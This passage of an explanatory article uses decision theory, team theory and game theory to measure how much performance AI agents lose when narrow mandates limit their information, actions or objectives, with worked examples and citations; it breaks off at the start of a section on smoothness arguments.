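# What Narrow Mandates for AI Agents Cost in Lost Performance

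## What is a narrow mandate, and what is its cost measured against?

A narrow mandate is an assignment that restricts an AI agent to part of a task by limiting what it may see, do, pursue or plan for. These agents are mostly large language models that repeatedly plan a step, act through software tools and observe the result. Organisations often split a job among several agents, much as they do among employees. The split lowers performance whenever one agent's best decision depends on what only another agent can see or do.

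Suppose a small workshop leaves its weekly spending to two agents. A purchasing agent buys steel and a scheduling agent books overtime. They share a budget that covers either a bulk order of steel or a week of overtime, but not both. In half of all weeks, the supplier offers a discount that makes the bulk order worth 1,500 dollars. Independently, in half of all weeks, a customer places a rush order that earns 4,000 dollars if the workshop pays for overtime. Only the purchasing agent sees the discount, and only the scheduling agent sees the rush order. The discount lapses on Monday, before the scheduling agent can commit any money, and the two agents cannot exchange messages. Both opportunities arise in one week out of four. In those weeks, a purchasing agent whose target is savings spends the budget on steel, and the more valuable rush order goes unfilled. A broad agent, meaning a single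 agent with all the information, permissions and goals of the whole task, could have skipped the steel and paid for overtime instead.

### What a mandate can limit

The workshop's agents are narrow in several ways. The purchasing agent has limited information because it cannot read the order book. The scheduling agent has limited actions because it cannot commit money on a Monday. The purchasing agent also has a narrow objective, since it works towards savings on materials rather than the workshop's profit. If its instructions cover only the current week, its time horizon is short too, and it will pass up cheap steel that the workshop needs next month.

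This division is close to the one in standard decision theory. Varaiya's *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (1972) described a decision problem by its agents, their preferences, the decisions open to each, what each observes, and each agent's model of how decisions lead to consequences. Limits on information, actions and objectives each change one item in that list. Who knows what when each decision is made is called the information structure. The time horizon is not a separate item, but usually enters through the preferences as a discount factor, the weight an agent gives to later results. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a "myopic" agent as one with a discount factor at or near zero.

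In practice, these limits overlap. Security engineers call a narrow limit on actions least privilege, which means granting no more access than the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a designer can apply it: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step calls for the tool, what the agent may pass to it (such as a recipient or an amount), how much of the output returns to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits. Withholding output restricts information, so a rule that an engineer classifies as a permission can also leave the agent with less information.

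Designers accept these limits mostly for safety and security. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) rests its case for task-by-task permissions on that point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that tight scope limits the damage when someone compromises an agent or the agent misbehaves. A small mandate also leaves less to audit and fewer situations to test, and some proposals for advanced AI would build whole systems out of bounded agents for similar reasons. The literature usually asserts the resulting loss of performance without measuring it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with firms about the agents they deploy, notes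 that constraining an agent makes it less flexible at solving problems but gives no figure. *Authorization Architectures* finds no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege and asks for a count of false denials and user burden alongside the attacks prevented. Benefits have been assumed too. Varaiya remarked that some of the team literature took for granted that decentralised decisions save computation, although working out the best rules for several agents seemed to need considerably more computation than for one.

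### Four values and three losses

Pricing a mandate takes four values, and the workshop is simple enough to compute them all.

Without restrictions, the best plan is to serve the rush order whenever there is one and buy the steel in weeks with a discount and no rush order. This plan earns an average of half of 4,000 plus a quarter of 1,500, or 2,375 dollars a week.

Under the limits, the purchasing agent can follow one of two rules when it sees a discount. It can buy steel in bulk or leave the money alone. Buying earns half of 1,500 from the steel, plus a quarter of 4,000 from rush orders in weeks without a discount, for a total of 1,750. Leaving the money alone frees it for every rush order and earns 2,000, so the best limited plan is never to buy in bulk. That plan earns 375 less than the best plan without limits. This gap is the restriction loss, the value lost even if the agents follow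 the best joint plan their limits allow, so it can be recovered only by changing the limits, not by improving the agents. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) proves a loss of this kind for agents that reach a decision from accumulating evidence. Under its constraints, every decentralised strategy, even the ideal one, stays at least a fixed gap behind the optimal centralised system. The gap can also be measured as a delay in reaching the same probability of error.

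The best limited plan asks the purchasing agent to ignore discounts, and an agent whose target is savings will not do that. It buys at every discount, and the average falls to 1,750. The further 250 is the objective loss: it arises because each agent pursues its own local objective instead of its part in the best joint plan. Economists have drawn the same line. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, modelled a large population of agents with private information and compared what happens when each serves its own interest with "the best society can attain maintaining information decentralized". Their reason for choosing that benchmark carries over to software agents. A comparison with the unrestricted optimum would charge bad incentives with losses that really come from missing information. (Team theory, the branch of economics that studies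 decision-makers with one goal and different information, makes the objective loss zero by assumption. *Incentives in Teams* takes up the less comfortable case, an organisation whose payoff expresses the goals of its head, while other members may have goals of their own.)

Real agents also make mistakes. Suppose the scheduling agent makes a booking error on one in ten of the rush orders it can afford to serve. These errors lower the average by another 100, and this last part of the drop is the execution loss.

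| Value | Weekly average (dollars) | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, nothing restricted | 2,375 | |
| Best plan within the limits | 2,000 | 375 (restriction) |
| Agents pursue local objectives well | 1,750 | 250 (objective) |
| What the real agents deliver | 1,650 | 100 (execution) |

The three parts add up to the total loss of 725. They would add up to the total for any task, because each middle value is added once and subtracted once.

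Restriction loss cannot be negative, because a planner without restrictions could always copy the limited plan. Objective loss cannot be negative either, because whatever the agents do to pursue their local objectives is itself one of the plans within the limits. Execution loss can be negative. If the purchasing agent overlooks one discount in five and the scheduling agent makes no errors, more money is left for rush orders and the weekly average rises from 1,750 to 1,800. Pursuing a badly chosen objective imperfectly can therefore improve results, which may explain a test in which more capable agents do worse together.

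### The ideal plan and the real broad agent

The ideal plan earns 2,375, but existing agents may not achieve that. A real broad agent has to read the supplier's offers and the order book together and weigh more combinations of actions, and it will get some of them wrong. If a third of its weeks go wrong and earn nothing, it averages about 1,583. The two narrow agents earn 1,650, so they do better than the real broad agent despite a total loss of 725 against the ideal. Comparison with the ideal plan shows the loss from dividing the work in principle, while choosing between two systems today requires comparison with the real broad agent. The measured gap is the total loss minus the broad agent's own shortfall, so it can be positive or negative, and it will change as broad agents improve even if the narrow ones stay the same.

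A study of simulated maintenance shows how a broad agent can fall short of a near-optimal plan. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect and repair the components of a deteriorating system. The combinations of states and actions grow exponentially with the number of components, and four components was the largest case for which their solver could produce a near-optimal central plan. In the version where the system runs as long as any one component works, they trained a single central agent ten times, giving it information about all four components. In its worst run, the agent learned to maintain only one component, while the near-optimal plan maintained two.

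The same study uses the ideal baseline for its decentralised agents, whose costs in that version averaged 10.3% above the near-optimal plan. Bhustali and colleagues note that such a gap combines the effects of restricted information and control with the errors of the learning algorithms. In the terms above, it is restriction loss plus execution loss, with no objective loss because all the agents share a common reward. The study's results don't show how the 10.3% splits between the two, which would require computing the best plan available to agents who each see only their own component.

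Researchers who test language models usually use a single model with the full problem as the baseline, because nobody can compute the ideal plan for most language tasks. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model the full problem and a chance to revise its answer, then compared its score with that of two copies that each held half of the problem and exchanged messages. They prove that the gap cannot be negative as long as the pair does no better than the optimal central policy. A few of their measured gaps were negative, which does not contradict the proof because the lone model is not the optimal policy. They also chose tasks that a lone model solves at a high rate, which keeps its score close to the optimal policy's. On harder tasks, the two could differ widely.

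Other comparisons favour decentralised systems outright. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) cites AgentNet, a system of agents with no central orchestrator, which reached higher accuracy than centralised multi-agent systems on benchmarks in mathematics, logical question-answering and function calling. This result is useful to someone choosing an architecture, but it cannot mean that removing the central orchestrator raised the best achievable score. It also doesn't show how a single broad agent would have done, because the centralised systems were themselves teams of agents.

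### Differences and ratios

The same loss can be stated as a difference (725 dollars) or as a ratio (31%). According to Robinson's *The Price of Anarchy* (2004), economists traditionally reported the difference between the social optimum and the outcome of self-interested choices, while computer scientists bounded the ratio, because a ratio stays the same when the problem scales up and does not depend on the units. The best-known such ratio, the price of anarchy, compares the best achievable total outcome with the worst outcome that is stable when each agent pursues its own objective. Robinson also reports that computer scientists use corresponding ratios for a lack of information and a lack of computing power, which are close to the restriction and execution losses.

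Unlike differences, which add, the successive ratios in the workshop are multiplied to get the overall ratio. They are 1.19, 1.14 and 1.06, and their product is 1.44, which is 2,375 divided by 1,650. The choice of reference point matters as much for ratios as for differences. Dividing the unrestricted optimum by the outcome under local objectives gives 1.36, while dividing the best limited plan by that same outcome gives 1.14. Only the second ratio isolates the effect of the agents' objectives.

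Ratios have their own weakness because they depend on what counts as part of the task. If the total also includes a steady 20,000 dollars a week that the workshop earns whatever the two agents do, the loss is still 725, but it drops from 31 percent of the total to about 3 percent. A small percentage may therefore mean that the task was divided well, or only that the total included income the agents couldn't affect.

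### A two-agent problem with an exact optimum

The workshop's choices are all-or-nothing, whereas most delegated work involves amounts: how much to buy, how many hours to book. A standard problem from team theory covers that case and is still small enough to solve by hand. Two agents choose amounts a1 and a2, and their joint payoff is

2·t1·a1 + 2·t2·a2 − a1² − a2² − 2q·a1·a2

The conditions t1 and t2 describe how favourable circumstances are for each agent's action. The squared terms give diminishing returns. The last term represents coupling, which is how much one agent's best action depends on what the other does or knows. When q is above zero, more of one action reduces the return on the other, as when both draw on the same budget. Let t1 and t2 be independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and let q = 0.5.

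*Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions* (Kriebel, 1968) connected payoffs of this quadratic form to decision rules for aggregate planning. Angeletos and Pavan use them because they make each agent's best response a linear function of what the others do, and suggest treating them as a second-order approximation to a wider class of problems with diminishing returns. The approximation is good near the optimum but of little use for tasks where a small mismatch ruins the result.

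The unrestricted optimum is what a broad agent could reach by seeing both conditions before choosing both amounts. Setting the derivative of the payoff with respect to each amount to zero gives

a1 = t1 − q·a2 and a2 = t2 − q·a1

Each extra unit of one action lowers the best level of the other by q. Solving the pair gives

a1 = (t1 − q·t2) / (1 − q²) and a2 = (t2 − q·t1) / (1 − q²)

Putting these back into the payoff cancels half of each reward term and leaves t1·a1 + t2·a2, which equals

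(t1² + t2² − 2q·t1·t2) / (1 − q²)

The average of t1² is its variance plus the square of its mean, which is 2, and the average of t2² is also 2. Because t1 and t2 are independent, the average of t1·t2 is 1. The expected payoff is therefore (2 + 2 − 1) / 0.75 = 4.

A special case confirms the average payoff of 4. Let each condition be 0 or 2 with equal chance, which gives the required mean and variance. When both are 0, the best choice is to do nothing, for a payoff of 0. In each of the other three combinations the best payoff is 16/3, so the average over the four is 4. A divided team will have trouble matching these payoffs because the ideal a1 depends on both conditions. When t1 is 2, the ideal a1 is 8/3 if t2 is 0 but 4/3 if t2 is 2, and an agent that cannot see t2 must choose the same a1 in both cases.

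## How much is lost when each agent sees only part of the situation?

An agent that cannot see the other's condition has to follow a rule that does well on average. Team theory is the study of such rules. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed beginning the scientific study of organisations with teams, a particularly simple kind. Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955, published in a journal in 1962) supplied the central theorem, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. Team members share a goal, and by Radner's (2018) definition in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, they also share beliefs. If they follow the best rules without error, their only loss is restriction loss.

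Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, states the general problem. The designer knows how likely each set of circumstances is and what each agent would observe in it. Before the agents observe anything, the designer gives each one a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and chooses all the rules together to maximise the expected payoff. Arrow contrasts this with older theories of planning, in which local units only supply information and a central authority makes the decisions.

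### The two-agent problem with private information

Suppose that agent 1 sees only t1 and agent 2 sees only t2. With full information, the best a1 was t1 − q·a2. Agent 1 no longer knows a2, but because the payoff is quadratic it needs only the average:

a1 = t1 − q·(average of a2)

The agents are in symmetric positions, so their actions have the same average, m. Averaging both sides gives m = 1 − 0.5m, so m = 2/3. Each agent's best rule is therefore to choose its own condition minus 1/3. As before, half of each reward term cancels at the optimum, leaving the average of t1·a1 + t2·a2. Each product averages 2 − 1/3, so the expected payoff is 10/3, or about 3.33, down from 4 with full information.

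The case in which each condition is 0 or 2 shows where the missing 0.67 goes.

| Conditions (t1, t2) | Payoff, full information | Payoff, private information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 5.33 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| Average over the four combinations | 4.00 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

The team loses three times as much when the conditions differ as when they match. *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) rewrites the cost of a quadratic team as the cost under full information plus a penalty for departing from the full-information actions. If the two actions depart by d1 and d2, the penalty here is d1² + d2² + 2q·d1·d2. When t1 is 2 and t2 is 0, a broad agent would choose 8/3 and −4/3 (a negative amount might mean selling steel back). The private rules give 5/3 and −1/3, so the first action is too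 low by 1, the second is too high by 1, and the penalty is 1. When both conditions are 2, each action is too high by only 1/3, and the penalty is 1/3.

For any mean μ and variance σ² of the conditions, the expected payoffs are

full information: 2μ²/(1 + q) + 2σ²/(1 − q²)

private information: 2μ²/(1 + q) + 2σ²

The term in μ is the same in both lines. Agents can plan for average conditions without seeing anything, so dividing the information can only worsen their response to variation. If the mean is zero, the μ terms vanish and agents with private information get 1 − q² of the full-information payoff. The fraction lost is exactly q², which is 1% when q is 0.1, 25% when q is 0.5 and 81% when q is 0.9. The sign of q doesn't affect this fraction, so separating actions that reinforce each other loses as much as separating actions that compete for a budget. In the numerical example the mean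 is 1, and the loss is only 17% of the total because much of the payoff comes from average conditions.

The q² result needs the conditions to be independent. If they have a correlation r and the best guess of one condition is a linear function of the other, the fraction lost becomes

q²(1 − r²) / (1 − q²r²)

When q is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the loss drops from 25% to about 11%, because each agent can infer much of what the other sees. The result also depends on the quadratic payoff. With other payoffs, an agent may have to consider the full range of the other's possible actions, and a single coupling number no longer determines the loss.

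### When best replies add up to the best plan

Each rule in the two-agent solution is the best reply to the other agent's rule. Team theorists call this property person-by-person optimality, and Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, treat it as a synonym for a Nash equilibrium among agents with a common cost. The best plan always has this property, since otherwise the designer could improve the total by changing one rule, but a plan can have it without being the best. Designers often search for rules as Nayyar (2014) describes, by fixing everyone else's rule and optimising one agent's. If they repeat this for each agent in turn until nothing changes, the result is person-by-person optimal but may not be the best plan.

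Radner's theorem gives conditions under which this cannot happen. In Yüksel and Saldi's version, which includes a later generalisation by Krainak and colleagues, the team must be static, meaning that no agent's action affects what another agent observes. The payoff must be smooth and jointly concave in all the actions, so that it has no separate peaks. Given some technical conditions on averages, any set of rules that satisfies each agent's own first-order condition is then optimal for the team. If the payoff is strictly concave, it is the only optimum.

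Joint concavity is a stronger condition than diminishing returns for each agent. An example is the two-agent payoff with both conditions set to 1, no negative amounts and q raised to 2. If agent 2 chooses 1/3, agent 1's best reply is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the same holds in reverse, so neither can gain by changing only its own action. Together they earn 2/3. They would earn 1 if one chose 1 and the other did nothing, but both would have to change their actions to get there. When the coupling is this strong, the best plan is to specialise, and agents that improve their actions one at a time can miss it even without uncertainty.

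### Committing a resource without seeing the others

Arrow's example measures how much private information lowers the payoff when inputs have to match. The payoff is concave but not smooth. Each of several managers holds one resource, and only that manager can observe how much of it there is. A joint product uses the resources in equal amounts, so output equals the smallest amount that anyone commits. Whatever a manager holds back earns a fixed value per unit in another use.

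Suppose two managers each control a resource whose supply is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit held back earns 0.25. With full information, each would commit an amount equal to the smaller supply, which averages 1/3. Joint production would then earn 1/3 on average, and the remaining third of a unit would earn 0.25 per unit, for a total of 0.417. With no joint production, the average total supply of 1 would earn 0.25.

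A manager who cannot see the other manager's supply risks committing units that find no match. Arrow proved that the best private rule is to commit everything up to a fixed cap, the same for every manager, and hold back the rest. Raising the cap slightly from y increases joint output only if both supplies exceed y, which has probability (1 − y)². Each manager whose supply exceeds y gives up 0.25 per extra unit committed, so the expected loss across both managers is 0.5(1 − y) per unit increase in the cap. The expected gain and loss are equal when y is 0.5. With that cap the team earns 0.354, compared with 0.333 if the managers commit everything. The best private rule loses 15% of the full-information total and 37.5% of the gain from producing jointly.

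Best replies would not have led to this cap, because every common cap from 0 to 0.75 is a best reply to itself. For example, if one manager never commits more than 0.3, anything the other commits above 0.3 is wasted. At a cap of 0, the managers produce nothing together. Radner's theorem does not apply because output has a kink where the two commitments are equal. Arrow uses best replies only to show that the optimal rules must be caps, then finds the right cap by optimising for the whole team.

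The loss grows as more resources have to match. If the supplies are still evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the outside values still add up to 0.5, private rules capture 62.5% of the gain from joint production with two resources, 41% with five, and about 36% with ten.

Arrow also considers partial reports, in which managers send the centre a signal about their supplies and receive a cap in return. When each manager reports only whether its supply is above or below 0.5, the best caps are 0.25 if both are below, 0.75 if both are above, and one third if they differ. This raises the expected value from 0.354 to 0.380, recovering about 42% of the loss from private information.

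### One exchange of prices and demands

Some messages recover nearly all the performance lost when each agent sees only part of the situation. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) models a resource manager who divides a supply among many enterprises. Each enterprise has its own manager, who makes a local decision, such as which production technique to use. Each enterprise's output has the same quadratic form as the two-agent payoff, with the delivered resource and the local decision as the two amounts and q as the coupling between them. Groves and Radner ask the reader to imagine a systems engineer programming a set of computers with limited communication channels, so the managers' motivation is not an issue.

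They compared four information structures. The last column of the table below gives the share of the value of complete communication that each captures when q is 0.5, the enterprises are alike and the total supply is fixed.

| Communication | What an enterprise manager knows | What the resource manager knows | Value captured with 2, 10 and 100 enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Its own conditions | The supply | 0% |
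| One price, one demand from each enterprise | Its own conditions and the supply | The supply and a summary of each enterprise's conditions | 86%, 97%, 99.7% |
| Full reports to the centre | Its own conditions and the supply | Everything | 86%, 97%, 99.7% |
| Complete | Everything | Everything | 100% |

The second and third rows have equal values because the resource manager can use only one number from each enterprise. Each enterprise has two uncertain conditions, one affecting the return on the resource and the other the return on the local decision. To divide the supply, the resource manager needs to know only how valuable another unit of the resource is to each enterprise once its local decision has adjusted, and this value depends on a single combination of the two conditions. An enterprise manager reveals that combination by stating how much the enterprise would buy at the announced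 price. The price depends only on the supply, so the enterprises can infer from it everything the resource manager knew when setting it. Planners usually repeat such exchanges until supply and demand balance, but Groves and Radner allow only one round and then look for the best decisions the managers can make with what they have learned.

Even full reports to the centre achieve less than complete communication, because each enterprise manager must make a local decision without knowing what the others asked for, and so cannot predict its own delivery exactly. With many enterprises, the others' unusual demands mostly cancel out and each delivery becomes predictable. The total loss stays below a fixed limit however many enterprises there are, while the value of communicating grows at least in proportion to their number, so the percentage lost tends to zero. In the case shown in the table, it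 is 1/(3n + 1) for n enterprises. Arrow's example shows the opposite trend because its output depends on the smallest commitment, and adding managers makes an unexpectedly small one more likely.

The best local rules do not maximise profit, even though the demand messages come from a profit calculation. A profit-maximising manager would choose the technique that suits the amount of resource it wants at the going price. But the resource manager has a limited supply to divide, and with two enterprises and q at 0.5, a manager who demands one more unit can expect to receive only about 0.43 of it. A manager following the best local rule prepares for the expected delivery, so its choice responds less strongly to local conditions than a profit-maximising choice would. No single price can correct this, because changing the price shifts every manager's choice by a constant and leaves the strength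 of its response unchanged. Groves had shown that suitable definitions of profit could induce the right behaviour, but those definitions involve charges that vary with the quantity delivered, like a bulk discount.

These results assume that outputs are quadratic and that the enterprises' conditions and the supply are independent. Groves and Radner report that each result has an approximate counterpart for outputs that are not quadratic. They argue that independence is reasonable when the uncertainty reflects local variation in technology and working conditions. It is less plausible for agents that all face the same customer or the same software fault.

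### When an action also carries information

In all these examples, no agent's actions changed what the others observed. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a counterexample with only two agents, in which one agent's action does affect what the other observes. Linear rules are not optimal there, even though the problem has the quadratic cost and normally distributed uncertainty that usually make them optimal.

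*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes a problem in which a number x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Agent 1 sees x exactly and may move it to a new value, for a penalty of k² times the square of the distance moved. Agent 2 sees the new value only through noise with a standard deviation of 1 and guesses it, for a penalty equal to the square of the error. A broad agent would leave x alone and report it exactly, with no penalty, so the team's entire penalty is restriction loss.

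In the most-studied case, k is 0.2 and σ is 5. If both agents use linear rules, they can do little about the noise. The lowest cost is 0.96, whether agent 1 does almost nothing and leaves agent 2 to guess, or accepts the movement cost of shrinking x almost to zero so that guessing becomes easy. If agent 1 instead moves every positive x to 5 and every negative x to −5, the movement costs 0.404 on average. Agent 2 then only has to tell 5 from −5, which it can almost always do, so its errors add almost nothing. This crude nonlinear rule has less than half the cost of the best linear one. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) used more elaborate rules to bring the cost down to 0.167, the lowest known at the time.

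The gain comes from signalling. Agent 1's action changes the quantity the team cares about and also makes it easier for agent 2 to read. For suitable parameters, rounding that quantity to a few separated values beats the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, found the same for bounded noise and for disturbances that an adversary chooses. They also argue that the core difficulty remains when the agents have a separate communication channel, so it doesn't arise only because messages are forbidden. The performance of the constructions stays within a constant factor of the optimum across all parameter values.

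Nobody had found an exact solution in more than fifty years, and Lu and Li proved that for much of the range of k and σ, no ordinary formula for one exists. When σ is at most 0.5, linear rules are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows and is about 1.98 when σ is 5. Below the threshold, no rule for agent 1 made of finitely many polynomial pieces is exactly optimal, and neither is any rule from a much wider class of well-behaved functions. The theorem covers only exact solutions, so a simple rule may still come very close to optimal.

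Ho and Chu showed that linear rules are again optimal in such problems if the information is partially nested, meaning that whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the other agent also has the information the first agent acted on. If agent 2 could see the original x, agent 1 would leave it alone and agent 2 would report it, and the total cost would be zero. A designer who passes one agent's result to another without the observations behind it creates the harder problem.

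### The work of finding the rules

To calculate a restriction loss, the designer must find the best limited plan, which can be much harder than finding the best plan for a broad agent. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general static team problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. With one agent, the static problem is easy when the possibilities can be listed, because the agent can pick the action with the highest expected payoff for each observation separately. With two agents, the best action for one observation depends on the other agent's whole rule for choosing actions, so the designer can't work out each observation's action on its own.

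Planning becomes harder when agents make repeated decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions, and receives one of two possible observations after each, can face 1,023 different histories at which it has to act. If it has two actions to choose from each time, it has 2 to the power of 1,023 possible rules. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two or more agents with different partial observations over a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. A single agent that sees the full state of the same kind of system can find its best plan in polynomial time.

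These are worst-case results, and a particular task may have structure that makes it easy, as the quadratic examples do. But a designer who searches for good rules and finds only poor ones cannot conclude that the mandate is the cause, since the search may have missed better rules. Language-model agents that must work out their own division of labour during a task have to do this search themselves, in addition to losing performance from limited information.

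### Evidence that travels through neighbours

We can sometimes calculate a lower bound on the loss without searching through the rules. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* proves a limit for agents that all want to answer the same question, such as which of several hypotheses is true. In each round, every agent makes a fresh observation and receives messages from its neighbours in a network. The proof assumes that observations are independent across agents and over time, that information from any agent can eventually reach any other, and that a message takes one round to cross each link. It does not restrict what messages contain, so agents may forward all their raw data, in which case they lack only the latest evidence from agents further away.

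When there are two hypotheses and every agent's evidence is equally informative and normally distributed, the resulting delay equals the average number of intermediaries between the agent and each member of the network, counting the agent itself and its direct neighbours as zero. In a ring of 25 agents, where each hears directly from only one other, the delay is about 11 rounds. If an observation's mean differs between the hypotheses by about 0.32 standard deviations, the probability of error in that ring ends up about 31 times that of a centralised classifier. For 50 agents, the delay is 23.5 rounds in a ring but only about 1.8 in a random network with roughly four links per agent. The delay grows in proportion to the number of agents in a ring, and with the logarithm of that number in the random network. If every agent can hear every other directly, there is no delay.

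Waiting doesn't close the relative gap, because the centralised classifier keeps collecting evidence too, and the ratio between the two error probabilities settles at a constant. But both probabilities fall towards zero at the same exponential rate, so the absolute difference soon becomes negligible for a decision that can wait. The loss matters most when a decision is urgent or when even rare errors do serious harm.

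Agents can reach this limit by relaying a labelled summary of how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. More commonly, each agent blends its neighbours' current beliefs with its own and discards the history. This method does worse than the limit in the two-hypothesis example because the same evidence reaches an agent by several routes, and the agent cannot tell that it has already counted it. The limit also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Earlier work showed that decentralised networks can match the centralised optimum in the long run when agents estimate a quantity and are scored by mean squared error.

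## How much is lost when each agent pursues only its own part of the goal?

Members of a team share one goal, but organisations often give each agent a separate target, as the workshop does. The resulting objective loss depends on how fully each agent's target includes that agent's effects on the others.

### Three targets for the two-agent problem

In this version of the earlier two-agent problem, q is 0.5 and each agent sees only its own condition. Part of the joint payoff clearly belongs to agent 1 (2·t1·a1 − a1²) and part to agent 2 (2·t2·a2 − a2²). The coupling term, −2q·a1·a2, belongs to neither, so a designer who writes a separate target for each agent has to decide where to put it.

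Suppose the designer leaves it out. Agent 1 maximises 2·t1·a1 − a1² by choosing a1 = t1, and agent 2 chooses a2 = t2. The joint payoff is then t1² + t2² − 2q·t1·t2, which averages 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose each agent bears half of the coupling term. Agent 1 maximises 2·t1·a1 − a1² − q·a1·a2, which gives

a1 = t1 − (q/2)·(average of a2)

By symmetry, both actions have the same average, m, so m = 1 − 0.25m and m = 0.8. Each agent chooses its own condition minus 0.2. The reward terms average 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 per agent, or 7.2 together. The average of each squared action is its variance plus its squared mean, 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so the two squared terms subtract 3.28. The coupling term subtracts another 0.64, which leaves a joint payoff of 3.28.

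If each agent's goal instead includes the whole coupling term, its condition becomes a1 = t1 − q·(average of a2). This is the condition for the best private rule, so the agents achieve the full 3.33.

| Each agent's target | Its rule | Joint payoff | Objective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own terms only | t | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Own terms and half the coupling | t − 1/5 | 3.28 | 0.05 |
| Own terms and all the coupling | t − 1/3 | 3.33 | 0 |

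If the two agents split the coupling penalty in half, their targets add up to the joint payoff, but each agent takes too much. An agent that takes one more unit causes the whole of the extra penalty, while its target counts only half. The targets that work best each count the full penalty, so together they count it twice and do not add up to the joint payoff. Counting half still removes 84% of the loss, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best action.

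For other means and variances, leaving out the coupling loses 2q²μ²/(1 + q). The variance does not appear because an agent that sees only its own condition responds to changes in it the same way under all three targets, which shift only its average action. The restriction loss, by contrast, did not depend on the mean. In this problem, then, poor targets do most harm when the work is steady and predictable, while missing information does most harm when conditions vary. When q is negative, each action raises the return on the other, so agents that leave out the coupling do too little. At q = −0.5, they lose 1 out of a possible 6.

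### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The rules in the table are Nash equilibria, which means no agent can do better on its own target by changing only its own rule. A problem can have several equilibria, some better than others, and which one the agents will reach may be hard to predict. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, therefore based the price of anarchy on the worst equilibrium. The two-agent problem has only one equilibrium for each pair of targets. Its price of anarchy, measured against the best private rules, is 1.11 when the agents leave out the coupling and 1.02 when each takes on half of it.

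*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) works through the standard introductory example, which comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns by one of two roads. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since x is never more than 1, no driver can save time by choosing the wide road. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour.

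If a fraction x took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be

x·x + (1 − x)·1

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. A driver who joins the narrow road considers only their own trip of x hours, but also slows everyone already there by a total of another x hours. The combined 2x hours equals the hour on the wide road when x is 1/2. Software agents that send requests to a shared server face the same problem if the server slows down under load.

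Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if the delay on every link is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, the same ratio as in Pigou's two-road example, whatever the size or shape of the network. With steeper delays, the ratio can be much higher. If the narrow road takes x^10 hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, everyone still uses it and spends an hour. Moving 21% of the drivers to the wide road would cut the average to 0.28 hours, so the ratio is 3.5, and it grows without bound as the power increases. For any continuous delays that never fall as traffic rises, total travel time in equilibrium is still no more than that of an optimal routing of twice as much traffic.

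The bound of 4/3 also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When a few agents each control a substantial amount, the bound for linear delays rises to 5/2. In Roughgarden's example, four agents on a triangular network can each take a direct link or a two-link detour. The total delay is 4 if all go direct and 10 if all take detours. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no agent gains by switching alone. The ratio of 5/2 therefore reflects a failure to coordinate, which the agents would avoid if they started on the direct links.

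When each agent pursues only its own goal, extra options can make the resulting equilibrium worse. In a network devised by the mathematician Dietrich Braess, traffic divides evenly between two routes and every trip takes 1.5 hours. Each route has one link that slows with traffic and one that always takes an hour. Adding an instant connection between the midpoints lets drivers take both of the links that slow with traffic and skip the fixed ones. Every driver does this, and every trip then takes 2 hours. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with four drivers in which a new road raises the average commute from 65 to 80 minutes. A new option can never lower the best total the agents could achieve, but it can lower the total they do achieve when each has a local target. In those cases, a tighter limit on their actions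 would help.

### The smoothness argument

Proofs of such bounds often follow a pattern that Roughgarden (2015) named a smoothness argument in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. When the total payoff is at least the sum of the agents' own payoffs, the argument runs as follows.

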